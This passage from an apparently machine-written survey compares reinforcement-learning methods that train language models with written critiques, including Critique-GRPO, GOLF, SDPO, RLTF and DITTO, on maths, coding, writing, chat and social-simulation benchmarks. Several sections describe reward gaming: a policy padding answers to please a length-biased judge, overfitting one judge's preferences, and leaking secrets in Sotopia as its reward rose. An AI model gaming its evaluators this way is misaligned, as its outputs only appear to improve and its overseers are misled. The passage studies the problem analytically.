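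Huang and colleagues later ran Critique-GRPO as a baseline for their own method, GOLF, on three maths contests. With Qwen3-8B, Critique-GRPO averaged 57.0%, GRPO 57.2% and GOLF 60.3%. With Qwen3-4B, the averages were 52.6%, 51.7% and 54.8% respectively. They were testing a rival method, and they turned off the models' extended reasoning, which Zhang and colleagues had left on for Qwen3-8B. Still, the benefit of Critique-GRPO seems to depend on the setting.

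GOLF scored 47.7% on LiveCodeBench with Qwen3-8B, compared with 47.5% for SDPO and 44.1% for GRPO. SDPO's lead over GRPO is less than half as large here as in the SDPO paper, mainly because GRPO scored higher here than it did there.

Both methods also improve exploration. They kept the policy's choices more varied during training than GRPO did, and on contest problems their advantage remained when the model had many attempts, up to 128 for GOLF and 256 for a version of Critique-GRPO. The advantage would disappear with more attempts if a method only made the model more reliable at repeating the solutions it already knew best.

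### When the critique is wrong

In Zhang and colleagues' diagnostic test, only 60% of the step-by-step critiques were valid. A model that follows a bad critique may make a nearly right answer worse. If the critic misread Ana and Ben's chat and wrote "Dinner should be on Thursday", the revision would probably say Thursday.

Critique-GRPO and GOLF address this by scoring the revision. A revision that says Thursday earns no reward. GOLF leaves failed revisions out of the group of original answers, while Critique-GRPO may include one when no revision succeeds, but its reward is never above the group average. RLTF-SD's advantage has a similar effect. A wrong critique then mostly wastes a sample, as long as the reward is correct. This may be why the choice of critic hardly mattered for Qwen2.5-7B. Average accuracy was between 46.8% and 48.0% with critics ranging from a specialised 7-billion-parameter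 model to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and was highest with the specialised model.

SDPO has no such check in its basic form. Its loss has no reward term, so the student moves towards whatever the teacher predicts after reading the feedback. SDPO suits programming because error messages are accurate, although *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* points out that a model can still misjudge what caused an error. Hübotter and colleagues stabilise training with a teacher that changes more slowly than the student, but a false comment can still distort that teacher's predictions.

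RLTF-FM learns to reproduce the critiques it is trained on, including any mistakes in them. Feedback conditioning has a similar weakness, because it teaches the model what gets praised, whether or not the praise is deserved. Luo and colleagues require only that the feedback isn't deceptive. When they tested vaguer comments in the style of ordinary users, average maths accuracy fell from 35.3% to 32.8%. That experiment covers low-quality feedback, which is a milder problem than consistently wrong feedback.

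#### Critiques from the model itself

Models can write their own critiques, which removes the need for a stronger model or a person. But a model that makes a mistake may also fail to notice it. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer, especially in smaller models, and self-criticism cannot supply a fact that the model doesn't know.

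Zhang and colleagues nevertheless got good results from self-critique. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1% when trained on its own critiques, 68.3% with GPT-4o's critiques, and 63.8% with plain GRPO. Mathematics may suit self-critique because a model can often find an error by redoing a calculation, and it can learn which revisions worked if the reward is reliable.

RLTF-FM trains a model to predict an outside critic's feedback, which also improves the model's own critiques. Song and colleagues let the trained model criticise and revise its answers for up to five rounds at test time. This model improved more than models trained with rewards alone, including one that had used reinforcement learning to improve its critiques. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds.

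### Results on human preferences

Scoring the revisions works well when a program can check the answer, but Zhou and colleagues' problem arises in tasks where it can't. In those tasks, the reward may have the same bias as the critique. Suppose a judge is biased toward long summaries. It comments that Ana and Ben's summary "could say more about what they discussed", the model adds padding, and the judge scores the new version higher. The policy then learns to pad sooner than it would have from scores alone.

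So the gains on puzzles and maths can't show whether text feedback reduces biased optimisation in RLHF. A few experiments are closer to the problem, but they all used language models as judges.

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write stories and tested it on LitBench, which has the same kind of task, and WritingBench, which also covers other kinds of writing. Scores run from 1 to 10.

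| Training | LitBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.20 | 5.71 |
| GRPO, one attempt | 6.83 | 5.92 |
| GRPO, two attempts | 6.41 | 6.29 |
| Feedback Descent | 8.25 | 5.30 |
| RLTF-SD | 8.80 | 6.71 |
| RLTF-FM | 8.40 | 6.39 |

RLTF-SD's lead over the better GRPO run shrinks from 2.0 points on LitBench to 0.4 on WritingBench. Feedback Descent, which improves text without changing the model's weights, did very well on LitBench but fell below the starting model on WritingBench. A high LitBench score may therefore partly reflect learning one judge's preferences in stories, so the smaller gain on WritingBench is the safer estimate of how much the writing improved.

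#### Open-ended chat

GOLF has the most direct comparison with a scalar reward. Huang and colleagues trained two models on 7,500 prompts from real conversations. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model supplied both rewards and critiques, and GPT-4o judged the results on five tests of chat and writing. The method in the second row of the table used the same kind of reward as GOLF, based on comparisons with a reference answer, but no critiques.

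| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| GRPO, comparison reward | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| GRPO, score from a written rubric | 40.1 | 67.1 |
| Critique-GRPO | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| GOLF | 50.2 | 69.3 |

The Llama result is hard to trust. It depends on GOLF's length-controlled win rate of 69.7% on AlpacaEval, but GOLF's ordinary win rate was only 53.4%, and the baseline's length-controlled rate was 43.2%. Elsewhere the paper gives GOLF's improvement over that baseline as 12.7%, which would make its length-controlled rate about 49%. GOLF's average would then be 46.7, and its lead over the best baseline would drop from 9.3 points to 5.8. The Qwen result, where GOLF leads by 2.2 points, has no such inconsistency.

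Critique-GRPO matched the plain comparison reward on Qwen3-8B and was only one point ahead on Llama, so adding critiques of single answers did little for chat. GOLF's gain depended on both the critiques and the other failed attempts. Average performance on these tests fell by 18.9% when Huang and colleagues removed the critiques and by 12.2% when they removed the other failed attempts. On maths, removing the critiques lowered performance by only 4.9%.

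They also report that GOLF learns about 2.2 times as fast as the baseline. On AlpacaEval, for example, it matched the baseline's final result in 80 training steps instead of 180. But GOLF generates a group of revisions as well as a group of first attempts for each prompt. If the groups are the same size, 80 steps of GOLF generate about as many responses as 160 steps of the baseline, so GOLF reaches the same result with about 11% fewer responses.

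#### Simulating people

The judgements in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) are subjective in a different way, because the model has to act like a particular person. The study trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ten such tasks with a method called DITTO. The model writes a draft, GPT-5-nano comments on it, and the model writes a refined version. GRPO then trains the model on drafts and refined versions together, as if it had written both without feedback. Another loss trains it to make good use of feedback.

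DITTO averaged 0.726, compared with 0.678 for plain GRPO and 0.533 for the starting model. Sun and colleagues say that the gains are larger on subjective tasks. But six of the ten tasks have an answer key, including some that sound subjective, such as choosing what a character in a novel decided to do. The gains follow a different pattern when these six are separated from the other four.

| Tasks | GRPO | DITTO | Gain |
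|---|---|---|---|
| Six with an answer key | 0.712 | 0.772 | 0.060 |
| Four open-ended | 0.628 | 0.656 | 0.029 |

The gain on open-ended tasks is about half as large, and on one of them, playing characters from books, DITTO did worse than GRPO. Each task had only about 100 test items, so the results for individual tasks are uncertain. For three of the four open-ended tasks, GPT-5-nano was the judge in both training and the final test, so a policy could also have scored well by learning that model's scoring preferences.

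In Sotopia, two characters with private goals hold a conversation, and the judge rates it on seven qualities, one of which is whether they keep their secrets. Plain GRPO, which trained on a single combined reward, made the model worse at keeping secrets as its reward rose. DITTO also used a scalar reward, but its secret-keeping did not decline. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the written comments, which can mention a minor quality that a combined score hides. The leaked secrets under GRPO closely resemble the padding and refusals that Zhou and colleagues describe as biased optimisation.

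SDPO did badly in the same experiment. Versions trained with its loss alone collapsed on most of the seven qualities, and adding GRPO helped but still left them behind DITTO. A plausible reason is that SDPO has no reward check, and the feedback here is opinion rather than an error message. Secret-keeping was the one quality that didn't collapse, but a character who says nothing useful also reveals no secrets, so a good score there would mean little by itself. DITTO's overall Sotopia score was 0.470, compared with 0.423 for GRPO.
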